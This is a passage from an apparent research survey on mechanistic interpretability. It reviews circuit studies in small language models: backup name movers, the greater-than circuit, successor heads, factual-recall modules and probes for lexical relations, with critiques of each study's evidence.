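The logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, though they had expected the circuit to stop working. Other heads made up for the loss, including eight that they labelled backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally and two attended mainly to John. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model learned this redundancy from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random.

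In a replication four years later, *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) found that the same three name movers helped the right answer most and the same two negative name movers hurt it most. Yet setting the three name movers' outputs to their averages slightly improved the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520. The heads whose job is easiest to describe therefore fail a simple test of necessity. The S-inhibition result held for name movers 9.9 and 10.0, but for 9.6 the effect was small and in the opposite direction.

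Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation for the compensation. They weakened a component's signal in steps instead of deleting it, and measured how much each later part contributed to the right answer at every step. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 when the signal has its normal value, 0 when it favours neither answer and -1 when it is reversed. A part with a negative γ works against the signal even in the untouched model. Suppose that a head has an own value of 0.2 and a γ of -0.5. It contributes -0.3 in a normal run and 0.2 once the signal is gone, so it looks as if the head has come to the rescue, although its response to the signal never changed.

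In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed such a line, all with a negative slope. This fits what Wang and colleagues observed in one of the negative name movers, head 10.7, which began to support the right answer after the name movers were removed. However, most of the evidence for the straight-line rule comes from a true/false task in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the rule holds more widely, backup heads are less of a threat to readable circuits than they seemed. The parts that compensate would already be active in the normal run, and researchers could look for them there.

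Redundancy still makes it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and the results stayed close when they removed random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone is no reason to prefer the larger one. Later evidence suggests that the task involves several mechanisms.

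A different test gives a much smaller number of heads. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, copied from another prompt, reliably make the model give that other prompt's answer. GPT-2 Small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random starting point, needed two each, and in each model exactly one pair of its 144 heads was enough. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. Evidently very few heads make the final choice of name, though they depend on earlier heads to determine which name that is. The results also show that models can perform a task equally well with different circuits.

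### Greater than

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task that requires comparing numbers, which is arguably more clearly a computation than choosing a name from the prompt. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. GPT-2 Small does this well. On average, it assigned valid two-digit years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

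Hanna and colleagues made the corrupted prompts by changing the last two digits of the starting year to 01, which makes nearly every continuation valid. A part of the model that normally favours years above 32 will then favour years above 01, including many that are wrong for the original prompt. They used path patching to identify seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 11, the last four layers in the model.

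The heads attend to "32" and write it into the residual stream at the final position, where the MLP blocks can use it. The MLP blocks of layers 9 and 10 then raise the scores of years above 32, and the layer 11 block does so for roughly the first fifty of them, which makes the model less likely to predict an overly long war. The layer 8 block acts mostly by influencing the other three. Corrupting that influence reduced performance by 39%, while corrupting the block's direct effect on the output reduced it by 14%.

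Hanna and colleagues also looked inside the MLP block of layer 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Corrupting most of these one at a time had almost no effect. No single neuron performs the comparison, because a neuron can only strengthen or weaken one fixed pattern of scores, and the right pattern differs for every starting year. But the ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of "greater than", and adding more made it sharper.

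When the rest of the model received the corrupted year, the circuit achieved a probability difference of 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. In the reverse experiment, where only the circuit received the corrupted year, the difference fell to -36.6, so the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. Unlike the name movers, the circuit therefore passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. A numerical relation can have a compact circuit in a model of 124 million parameters, even though the computation is spread over four MLP blocks.

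Hanna and colleagues then tried the circuit on other prompts. In the table, YY stands for any two-digit number.

| Prompt | GPT-2 Small's answer | Role of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| An event that started in 17YY and ended in 17… | Above YY, correct | Gives 98.8% of performance |
| A price range from 17YY dollars to 17… | Above YY, correct | Gives 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17… | Above YY, correct | Gives 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more MLP block and two more heads |
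| 17YY is smaller than 17… | Always YY, wrong | The model relies on other parts |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16… | About equally above and below YY | The model relies on other parts |
| An event that ended in 17YY and started in 17… | Above YY, wrong | The model relies on the circuit |
| An event that lasted from 7YY BC to 7… | Above YY, wrong | The model relies on the circuit |

GPT-2 Small's mistakes show that the circuit is broader than one sentence template but narrower than the mathematical relation. The model applies "greater than" to BC dates, where later years have smaller numbers, and fails to apply it when the prompt states the comparison outright. Hanna and colleagues place the circuit between memorisation and general ability. They point out that the MLP blocks could simply store, for each starting year, a list of the later years.

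They also could not explain how the MLP blocks read the year. In the vectors that reach these blocks, the starting years lie in order along a curve. Removing the dimensions that contain this curve had little effect, even though the curve looks like an obvious basis for comparing years. Deleting all the information about the year that a linear probe could read only reduced the probability difference from 81.7 to 64.7. As with the bracket-matching models, a pattern that people can easily see may contribute little to the answer.

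### The next day, month and number

Gould, Ho and colleagues described an even smaller circuit in a post on the forum LessWrong. They gave GPT-2 Small seven prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and found that two attention heads were mostly responsible for predicting the next day. Head 9.1 was the only head that consistently scored the next day above the other six. Head 10.3 copies the day named in the prompt, which keeps the answer among the days of the week.

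To test how few components the task requires, they kept these two heads and the MLP blocks of layers 0 and 9, set everything else to zero, and forced both heads to attend only to the day. The reduced model gave the right day for all seven prompts. It also gave the right month for 11 of 12 prompts, although they had not designed it for months, and its only error was "Aug" for "August". For numbers, head 9.1 worked without the other head or the layer 9 MLP block, and the reduced model correctly continued 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100. The full model did badly on this task.

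That last comparison calls for caution, because a reduced model that outperforms the original is not a faithful description of it. In the full model, head 9.1 gives only 21% of its attention to the day and most of the rest to the start of the text. When Gould and colleagues left attention unchanged and set the other components to their averages, the two heads were not enough, and they had to add three more from layer 8. The experiment shows that head 9.1 can turn an item into its successor, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on that ability.

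Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, later found heads of this kind in models of various architectures and sizes. The heads use shared internal features that correspond to a number's remainder after division by ten, so 7, 17 and 27 have the same feature. Successor heads also perform unrelated tasks, so even these unusually clear components are polysemantic.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) examined the components around such a head when the model has to recognise the sequence first. The prompts placed digits, number words or months in short sentences, such as a series of people born in February, March and April, and GPT-2 Small had to predict the next item. The corrupted prompts contained items of the same type in random order. Lan and colleagues then removed components one at a time as long as at least 80% of the logit difference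 remained.

The three resulting circuits shared four important heads, 0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1. Removing any one of them from a circuit reduced that circuit's score by 28% to 79%. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a sequence. In a prompt that mixed months in order with digits out of order, it linked the months but not the digits. Head 7.11 moves this information to the final position, with more weight on recent items. Head 9.1 then attends to the last item and raises the score of its successor.

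The MLP block of layer 9 matters even more, since removing it reduced the score by over 90%, but its role is disputed. Lan and colleagues converted the model's internal vectors into word scores and found that the next item usually scored higher than the last one only after this block. They concluded that the block largely works out the successor and that head 9.1 may only reinforce it. Gould, Ho and colleagues saw a similar shift on the days of the week and concluded that the block suppresses the copied day so that the answer from head 9.1 can score higher. Both readings fit the shift in scores. Evidence from the reduced model supports the second reading for days, since the model got most of them right before the block was added, but it ran under very artificial conditions.

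Lan and colleagues found similar heads in Llama-2-7B, a larger model than those considered here. Switching off the heads of any one of the three circuits made it fail on at least 96% of prompts that counted up by ones and at least 98% of two-digit additions, compared with 3% and 33% for random sets of heads. This reuse means that the "months circuit" is not specific to months, but it is encouraging for those who expect readable circuits, because a model that handles months and digits with the same heads is using what they have in common.

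### Across training and model size

Interpreting a circuit has little value if the circuit is an accident of one training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four tasks, including indirect object identification and greater-than, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

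All but the weakest models learned each task after a similar amount of training, regardless of size. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, about when the models began to identify the indirect object.

After that, individual heads kept changing roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5.9, lost that role late in training while head 11.0 gained it. Performance stayed steady throughout. Similarly, He and colleagues found that the smallest set of heads that carried the answer in one of their GPT-2 models grew from two to three and shrank back to two in the second half of training, with no matching change in accuracy.

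Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm changed along with the heads by splitting the method for indirect object identification into three steps and scoring each one throughout training. For example, they corrupted the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers and compared the damage with the damage from corrupting all the earlier heads that feed the name movers. The scores were stable in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in which heads write the answer to the output.

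These scores are good evidence that the same roles persist, but they don't rule out other mechanisms. At each stage of training, Tigges and colleagues first selected the heads that behaved like name movers or S-inhibition heads, then measured how much of the effect those heads explained. If a step scores 60%, a second mechanism could account for the remaining 40%, and that mechanism could change without affecting the score.

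The algorithm also varied somewhat between models. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, though larger models did. In the Pythia models, heads that lower the scores of earlier words helped by suppressing the repeated name, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 Small mainly suppressed the correct name. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Heads in different models can therefore be expected to play similar roles, but researchers have to identify them again in each model and will probably find more of them in a bigger one. Tigges and colleagues tested only one family of models and checked the algorithm in detail for only one task, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

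### Why these tasks are favourable

All these tasks have answers that are easy to score. Wang and colleagues used only first names that are single tokens. Hanna and colleagues left out years such as 1700 because GPT-2 Small encodes them as one token, not as "17" and "00". Lan and colleagues stopped their sequences at twelve, partly to match the months, and found that the model could not continue number words beyond twenty. They also kept only sentence templates for which the model gave the right item at least twice the probability of the wrong one. These precautions are sensible, but the resulting circuits describe the model where it is most reliable.

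Fixed templates also help. Wang and colleagues used 15, and the two names, the place and the gift have the same grammatical roles in each. Such templates make it easy to write a corrupted prompt that changes only a name or a year, and to average a head's output over many sentences without mixing up positions. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives similar reasons for choosing indirect object identification and adds that there is already a literature to compare with. Researchers therefore tend to return to tasks that have worked before, so the number of papers on such circuits is a poor measure of how many relations have them.

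The main advantage is that the prompt contains either the answer or the item just before it in a sequence. Attention heads can therefore do much of the computation, and researchers can see where a head attends and check what it copies. They have had less success explaining MLP blocks, even in these examples. Wang and colleagues left them out, Hanna and colleagues could not establish how they read the year, and the role of the layer 9 block in continuing a sequence is still disputed.

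## The case that it depends on the relation: stored facts

Research on stored facts gives the best support for the view that a readable circuit exists for some relations and not for others. A model completing "The capital of France is" cannot copy "Paris" from the prompt, so the name movers that solve indirect object identification cannot supply the answer. Researchers can change the country and the relation separately inside a small model and predict the new answer for capitals, currencies and languages, but the same method mostly fails for synonyms and antonyms.

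### The order of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described recall as a sequence of three steps, which later researchers still use as a reference point. Applied to the capital of France, the steps are:

1. At the token "France", MLP blocks in the early layers add many attributes of the country to the residual stream.
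2. Information about the relation moves from "capital" to the final token, "is".
3. The vector at the final token acts as a query to the enriched vector at "France" and extracts the attribute that fits, usually through attention heads.

Geva and colleagues found this order by intervening on the attention links between tokens. Information reached the final position at two critical points, first from the relation's tokens and then from the subject's. The heads in the third step move information, but they often also link subjects to attributes through their own weights, so the link between France and Paris may be stored partly in MLP blocks and partly in attention heads.

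*Relation Before Entity*, by Divyansh Agarwal, reports the same order and measures the delay between the relation's arrival and the subject's. To test the relation, Agarwal copied the final token's vector from "The official language of France is" into the run on "The capital of France is", one layer at a time. If the model then answered "French", the vector carried the relation. To test the subject, Agarwal copied the vector from the prompt about Japan's capital and looked for "Tokyo". Agarwal counted each as in control from the first of two consecutive tested layers at which more than 40% of its swaps worked.

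| Model | Layers | Relation in control from | Subject in control from | Delay | Delay with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | layer 6 | layer 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | layer 16 | layer 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 32 | layer 14 | layer 24 | 10 | 6 |

The relation came first in every model and at every threshold from 20% to 50%. The length of the delay is much less certain, because it shrinks by two thirds in Llama-3.2-3B when the threshold rises from 40% to 50%, and Agarwal tested only every other layer.

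Agarwal then copied the final token's vector from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about France's capital, so that both the relation and the subject differed. In the middle layers, the usual answer was "French", which combines the copied relation with the original subject. At the best layer, 81% to 86% of swaps in the three small models gave this kind of answer, and at most 11% gave the other prompt's own answer (here, "Japanese"). In late layers, "Japanese" became the usual answer. So in the middle layers, the vector seems to contain "official language of" without any particular language. This is good evidence that the model represents the relation separately.

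When Agarwal copied the vector at the subject's token instead, the answer changed in 90% to 100% of early-layer and middle-layer swaps, compared with about 2% for swaps at the final token. In late layers, the pattern reversed. However, replacing the vector at "France" in an early layer is almost the same as replacing the word, so later MLP blocks can still look up Japan's capital. The experiment shows when information about the subject leaves its token, but it can't show when the model recalls "Tokyo". Agarwal also doesn't claim to have found the heads and MLP blocks responsible.

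### A relation as a matrix

Many components take part in recall, but their combined effect may be simple. Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2024) that a linear formula can approximate the step from subject to answer:

o ≈ W s + b.

Here s is the model's enriched vector for the subject, and o is the vector from which the model produces the answer. Each relation has its own matrix W and offset b, which are the same for every subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for France is (2, 1) and the vector for Japan is (1, 3). If W doubles the first number and b subtracts 1 from the second, the results are (4, 0) and (2, 2). The formula works for capitals if the first result is close to the model's vector for "Paris" and the second is close to its vector for "Tokyo".

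The formula fits only some relations, which is one reason to expect that small models don't handle all stored facts in the same way. But the matrix describes only the combined effect of a series of layers on the subject's vector, so a good fit doesn't show which heads and MLP blocks make up the circuit. The model could also recall a fact through a small set of components whose combined effect is not linear, so a bad fit doesn't rule out a circuit.

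### Answers that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, proposed that a model arrives at "Paris" by adding several independent contributions, each too weak to determine the answer alone. Suppose one group of heads responds to "capital" and adds 2 to the logits of "Paris", "Rome" and "Tokyo". Another group responds to "France" and adds 2 to the logits of "Paris", "French" and "Europe". Each group alone leaves three candidates tied, but together they add 4 to the logit of "Paris" and only 2 to each of the others.

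The first group corresponds to what Chughtai and colleagues call relation heads. From the final token, these heads attend mostly to the words that express the relation and little to the subject. A relation head must contribute over ten times as much to the logits through the relation's tokens as through the subject's, averaged over prompts with the same relation. Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the right type, which helps explain why models often rank wrong answers of that type just below the right one. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest relation heads, performance did not fall on average, so these heads do not seem to depend on the subject even indirectly. Preliminary results suggested that this independence is weaker in larger models.

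If recall is additive, it is hard to identify a single circuit for capitals. In the example, removing the relation heads lowers "Paris" from 4 to 2 and "Rome" from 2 to 0. The logit difference between the two cities is still 2, so a search that uses this metric would discard the relation heads. If the researcher compares "Paris" with "French" instead, removing the same heads reduces the difference from 2 to 0, and the search would keep them. The choice of answers to compare, like the choice of corrupted prompt, can change which circuit a search finds.

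Additive recall also makes a circuit's boundary harder to define. When many heads each contribute a little, the model may work without any particular one, and any cut-off between the circuit and the rest of the model is somewhat arbitrary. Individual heads can still be interpretable, since "raises the scores of capital cities" clearly describes what a head does.

### Knowledge circuits in GPT-2 and TinyLlama

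Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for whole circuits behind stored facts. They took their relations from Hernandez and colleagues' collection of 47, which includes facts, commonsense, word relations and social biases. For each relation, they set the model's connections to zero one at a time and removed each connection if the log-probability of the right answer barely fell.

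The table gives their results for GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). Each score is the percentage of prompts on which the right answer was among the ten highest-ranked tokens, which is a lenient standard.

| Relation | Connections in circuit | Circuit, prompts used to build it | Full model, test prompts | Circuit, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 451 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
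| Country to language | 329 | 100 | 16 | 75 |
| Landmark to country | 278 | 60 | 16 | 36 |
| Person to native language | 92 | 76 | 50 | 76 |
| Adjective to antonym | 573 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Word to first letter | 432 | 88 | 36 | 16 |
| Word to last letter | 230 | 72 | 76 | 76 |
| Object to broader category | 102 | 68 | 64 | 52 |
| Fruit to inside colour | 433 | 20 | 93 | 13 |
| Occupation to work location | 422 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
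| Name to religion | 423 | 50 | 42 | 42 |
| Name to birthplace | 276 | 57 | 7 | 57 |
| Occupation to age | 413 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Occupation to gender | 226 | 66 | 100 | 66 |

On the prompts used to build them, the circuits scored 73% on average with less than a tenth of the model's connections, but scores varied widely between relations. The circuit for languages reproduced every answer, while the circuit for fruit colours reproduced only one in five, even though it had about a hundred more connections.

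The test prompts are less informative. The full model scored zero on capitals, so we can't judge the circuit by its own score of zero. The model's score is also hard to reconcile with another table in the same paper, in which GPT-2 Medium has the right capital among its top ten tokens for all 24 countries in the dataset.

The circuit outperformed the full model on five relations. Yao and colleagues suggest that the rest of the model adds noise that obscures the stored facts. But a circuit that outperforms the full model is weak evidence of what the model normally relies on, as with the reduced model for days of the week. Zero ablation may also have distorted the scores.

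Their analysis of a single fact is easier to interpret. For "The official language of France is", head 14.13 attends to the relation and its output favours words such as "language". Head 14.7 attends to "France", and its output already favours "French". Both feed the MLP block of layer 17, after which "French" is the top candidate at the final position. Removing head 14.7 from the circuit made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, as if the model still represented the relation but not the country. Removing head 14.13 made filler words such as "a" and "that" more likely.

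Some of these heads work for several relations. Head 7.14 appears in the circuits for official languages and official currencies, and head 21.12 appears in the circuits for languages, birthplaces and the country of a city. Yao and colleagues suggest that such heads may be tied to a topic rather than a single relation. The circuit also changes with the prompt. When a worked example preceded the question, new heads appeared that attended to the example. For comparatives such as "smaller", removing these new heads lowered the score from 62 to 33, while removing random heads lowered it only to 58.

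In TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), the important parts were more concentrated. The right answer rose sharply in the ranking over a few layers, but gradually in the GPT-2 models. For "The mother tongue of Thierry Mugler is", heads 15.3 and 17.19 produced "French" directly. Yao and colleagues speculate that the difference is related to how much knowledge each model can hold, but they did not test this.

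### Modules for countries and relations

The strongest evidence for separate, readable parts comes from studying features rather than whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to look for modules (groups of features that become active together) in Gemma 2 2B. They tested facts about ten countries, translations of eleven English words and changes to eight verbs, all of which the model got right.

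To find modules, Deng and colleagues used prompts with three worked examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima", followed by the question. At every layer, they kept the five most active features at each token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then discarded features active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, because these are too general to interpret. Each connected group that remained was a module. Typically, only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect on the answer when switched off.

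Switching off the China module in the question about China's capital lowered the probability of "Beijing" from 97% to below 5%, and the top answers became "Madrid" (39%), "Warsaw" and "Rome". The model still named a capital, but of the wrong country. Switching off the capital module instead made "the", "China" and "Beijing" the top answers, none above 12%. The modules were also consistent across prompts. The main China module was identical for questions about the capital and the currency, and the language modules for China and Nigeria differed in only a few links.

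Deng and colleagues then tried to produce specific wrong answers. They switched off the module for one concept in the prompt and amplified another module by raising each of its features by a fixed fraction of the highest value they had observed. The prompts were direct questions without worked examples, so the modules had to work in a new format. When they swapped the China module for the Nigeria module on the question about China's capital, the model answered "Abuja" with 87% probability.

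Deng and colleagues could also replace the country and the relation at the same time. In a question about China's currency, amplifying the Nigeria and capital modules made the model output "Abuja" (70%), and amplifying the Nigeria and language modules made it output "English" (96%). The prompt mentioned neither Nigeria nor the new relation. Some answers were close but wrong. In a question about China's language, amplifying the Nigeria and capital modules made "Lagos" the top candidate, ahead of "Abuja".

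The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the intended answer. The relation in the last two columns is the one the researchers were trying to impose.

| Relation | New subject only | New relation only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Currency | 93 | 85 | 77 |
| Language | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| Translation into Spanish | 74 | 100 | 57 |
| Translation into French | 74 | 95 | 69 |
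| Translation into German | 78 | 100 | 67 |
| Synonym | 61 | 0 | 2 |
| Antonym | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Past tense | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Capitalisation | 18 | 31 | 16 |
| First letter | 57 | 81 | 79 |

For synonyms and antonyms, replacing the verb worked about half the time, but turning another question into one about synonyms or antonyms never did. Deng and colleagues explain that the capital module can make city names more likely while the country module determines which city. An antonym module has no such list of words to promote, because almost any word could be the opposite of another, and the right one depends on the sense and part of speech. The past tense has definite answers, but every verb has a past tense, so a module that promoted all of them would be inefficient. Deng and colleagues suspect that attention heads handle these relations instead, in line with earlier work on heads that carry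 a task from examples to the answer.

This explanation is plausible, but part of the difference may come from the method. For country facts, Deng and colleagues could use the features a module shared across all its prompts. For verbs, they had to merge several modules and choose them separately for each combination of verb and relation. The resulting verb modules were less specific. Switching them off reduced accuracy on country facts to 73%, whereas switching off country modules left accuracy at 100% on verb questions and 93% on translation.

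Most of the failed attempts to change a verb relation also produced nonsense, such as one repeated word. In those cases the amplification had broken the model, so the failure is weak evidence about whether an antonym module exists. Choosing a separate amplification strength for each relation did not help with synonyms or antonyms. Agarwal's experiments, whose prompts include opposites and past tenses, suggest that copying the whole vector may still transfer relations of this kind, though the published curves average over several pairs of relations. Studies that probe or patch word-meaning relations directly provide better evidence about them than these failed swaps.

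The successes should also be discounted somewhat, because Deng and colleagues picked the modules by hand, partly by looking for those whose removal changed the answer in the expected way, and reported results at the amplification strength that worked best. Replacing the country succeeded 96% of the time at that strength but only 54% at twice the strength. Selection is unlikely to explain everything, given the new question format, and the same approach worked about as well in the larger Gemma 2 9B. But when the approach used transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate MLP blocks, only 27% of attempts to change the language of a translation succeeded.

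The modules are not circuits in the full sense. The links between features are correlations, and nobody has shown that one feature causes the next to become active. The rest of the model also keeps running during every test, so the experiments do not show that a country module and a relation module are sufficient on their own. They probably aren't, since switching off the general features that Deng and colleagues had discarded made the output incoherent. But whole modules are more effective than single features. Replacing both the country and the relation succeeded 90% of the time with whole modules, compared with 75% with only the most influential feature for each.

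Eight of the ten country modules begin in the first layer, while the modules for country relations occupy only the later half of the network. This seems to contradict Agarwal's order, but the two studies measure different things. A country module can begin early because the country's name is in the prompt, and Agarwal also found information about the country early, at the name itself. In Agarwal's order, the relation comes first only in that it controls the final position sooner. The studies also used different models, so their layer numbers are not directly comparable.

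### How recall forms during training

Relations also differ in when a model learns them, though the most detailed evidence comes from a model above the size limit used here. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed 160 facts through 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and compared the snapshots with the finished model. Accuracy on location-based relations, such as the capital of a country or the city of a company's headquarters, reached 80% after about 104 billion tokens of training. Name-based relations, such as the author of a book or the director of a film, took about 293 billion. Shortly before that point, the right name was often already among the model's top ten candidates, so the remaining difficulty was ranking it first.

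Hakimi and colleagues think that names take longer because the training data contain more prominent people than prominent places. But their location-based group also includes the sport an athlete plays and the official language of a country. The answers to these are not places but come from a short list, so the gap may reflect the number of plausible answers more than anything about locations. How often each fact occurs in training could matter too. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) studies this in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and TinyLlama by building separate circuits for facts that occur once, two to five times, or more often during further training.

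Hakimi and colleagues identified which parts of OLMo-7B contributed to its answers by tracing the largest contributions back from each output token. During training, the number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. At first, nearly all of the active heads contributed to text of every kind. The number of heads specific to one relation rose from 8 to 78. The number that mattered for individual facts, but did not contribute regularly to the relation as a whole, rose from 11 to 99.

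General heads had a 95% chance of keeping their role from one training snapshot to the next, compared with 48% for fact-specific heads. MLP blocks mostly stayed general, though this analysis would not detect a specialised group of neurons inside a block. Hakimi and colleagues assigned these roles from estimated contributions and did not test them by switching the heads off. If the estimates are right, recalling two different capitals can depend on partly different heads in the same model, and those fact-specific heads are the most likely to change as training continues.

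## The case that it depends on the relation: word meanings and links between clauses

The failed swaps by Deng and colleagues do not show how small models handle word meanings. Other researchers have looked directly for four relations: antonymy (hot and cold), synonymy (big and large), hypernymy (dog to animal) and hyponymy (dog to beagle).

### Reading a relation from a pair of words

In March 2026, Diera and Scherp looked for these relations in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and the larger Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 word pairs per relation from WordNet, a database of English words, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B". At every layer, they averaged the model's vectors over the sentence and trained a linear probe to classify the relation. The training and test pairs shared no words, so the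 probe could not succeed by memorising words.

The table shows the probe's accuracy at its best layer, in percent. A random guess among the five classes would be right 20% of the time.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 68 | 73 | 98 |
| Hyponymy | 58 | 64 | 84 |
| Hypernymy | 54 | 56 | 75 |
| Synonymy | 49 | 54 | 74 |
| Unrelated | 55 | 68 | 93 |

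Antonymy was the easiest relation to read in every model, and synonymy was the hardest. Synonymy's last place is less certain in Llama, where it is almost level with hypernymy at the best layer and scores higher on average across layers (72% to 66%).

Antonyms are surprisingly easy to identify, given that opposites occur in much the same contexts. People and days can be happy or sad, so a model that learns from contexts might well confuse antonyms with synonyms. Diera and Scherp found that, in most layers, the two words' vectors were about as similar overall for antonyms as for synonyms. The probe could still tell them apart because it can give more weight to some directions in the vectors than to others.

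No particular layer seems to handle these relations. Probe accuracy was spread broadly over the middle layers of each model, and the best layer varied with no consistent order. Probes usually did better on the full residual stream than on the output of attention or MLP blocks alone. These results don't point to a small set of components that researchers could test.

Diera and Scherp also tested whether the probe detects the direction of a relation. They swapped the two words in each hypernym and hyponym pair and swapped the labels to match. A probe that detects direction should be equally accurate on the original and swapped pairs. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points for hypernym pairs, but by 24 to 29 for hyponym pairs, from 74% to 45% in GPT-2 Small and from 89% to 65% in Llama. Accuracy on unrelated pairs, whose label stays the same, fell by at most 4 points. The probe must therefore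 classify many hyponym pairs using something other than their direction, perhaps the kinds of words that tend to occur in them.

### Adding and removing the signal

Diera and Scherp used sparse-autoencoder features to test for causal effects. They ranked the features by how much weight a probe gave them for each relation and kept the top 296 in the two small models and the top 256 in Llama, under 1% of the total in each. They then added these features to the vectors for unrelated pairs, to see whether the probe would detect the relation, and removed them from the vectors for related pairs, to see whether it would stop detecting it.

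In the table, "added" is the percentage-point increase in the share of unrelated pairs that the probe assigned to the relation. "Removed" is the percentage of the relation's own pairs that the probe first classified correctly and then got wrong.

| Relation | Pythia-70M: added | Pythia-70M: removed | GPT-2 Small: added | GPT-2 Small: removed | Llama 3.1 8B: added | Llama 3.1 8B: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
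| Antonymy | 16 | 21 | 3 | 13 | 79 | 62 |
| Hyponymy | 16 | 20 | 4 | 14 | 75 | 41 |
| Hypernymy | 25 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 69 | 35 |
| Synonymy | 19 | 14 | 2 | 5 | 66 | 24 |

Only Llama showed strong effects. Equally large random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect, so the choice of features mattered.

Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama represents hypernymy redundantly, because the signal is easy to add but hard to remove, and that it represents hyponymy through a more compact set of features. The drop rates of 35% and 41% hardly support this distinction. The probe's margin (its score for the right relation minus its score for the closest rival) is better evidence, since it fell about five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy. The margin also fell more for hyponymy in the two small models, but those effects were weak.

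For small models, the main result is the gap between the two tables. A probe could identify 73% of antonym pairs in GPT-2 Small, but adding the features it relied on most made the probe label only 3% more of the unrelated pairs as antonyms. Nobody has used this method to find features with a strong causal effect on the relation. The signal may be spread over more features than Diera and Scherp allowed, or the autoencoder for GPT-2 Small may divide it up badly. GPT-2 Small could also have a circuit for producing antonyms that this experiment would miss, because Diera and Scherp never prompted the model for an opposite.

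The strong effects in Llama don't establish a circuit either. The probe selected the features and also measured their effect, so Llama might not use them when it completes "The opposite of hot is". Yao and colleagues searched for an antonym circuit using the model's own answers, but GPT-2 Medium failed all their test prompts for that relation. Diera and Scherp also did not work out what the individual features respond to, so the 256 features are still far from a readable circuit.

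### Why synonyms form no clear pattern

Another way to study these relations is to ask whether a word's position among the model's vectors is enough to reveal how it relates to other words. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, tested this with nouns that came from separate sentences, so the model never processed the two words of a pair together. They expected that all the hypernyms of a word would lie in one region and all its synonyms in another. Their probe gives every relation r a score,

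score(r) = wᵀ W_r v,

where w and v are the vectors for the two words and W_r is a matrix that the probe learns for the relation. Multiplying w by the matrix gives a direction, and the score is high if v lies far along it. The probe therefore succeeds if flat boundaries can separate a word's hypernyms from its synonyms, and both from unrelated words.

The only small language model in the study was ModernBERT-large (395 million parameters), which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Cao and colleagues compared it with two models of 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, and with fastText, an older method that gives each word form one fixed vector. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of true pairs it finds. Cao and colleagues subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors, so zero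 means the probe found no pattern.

| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT-large | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
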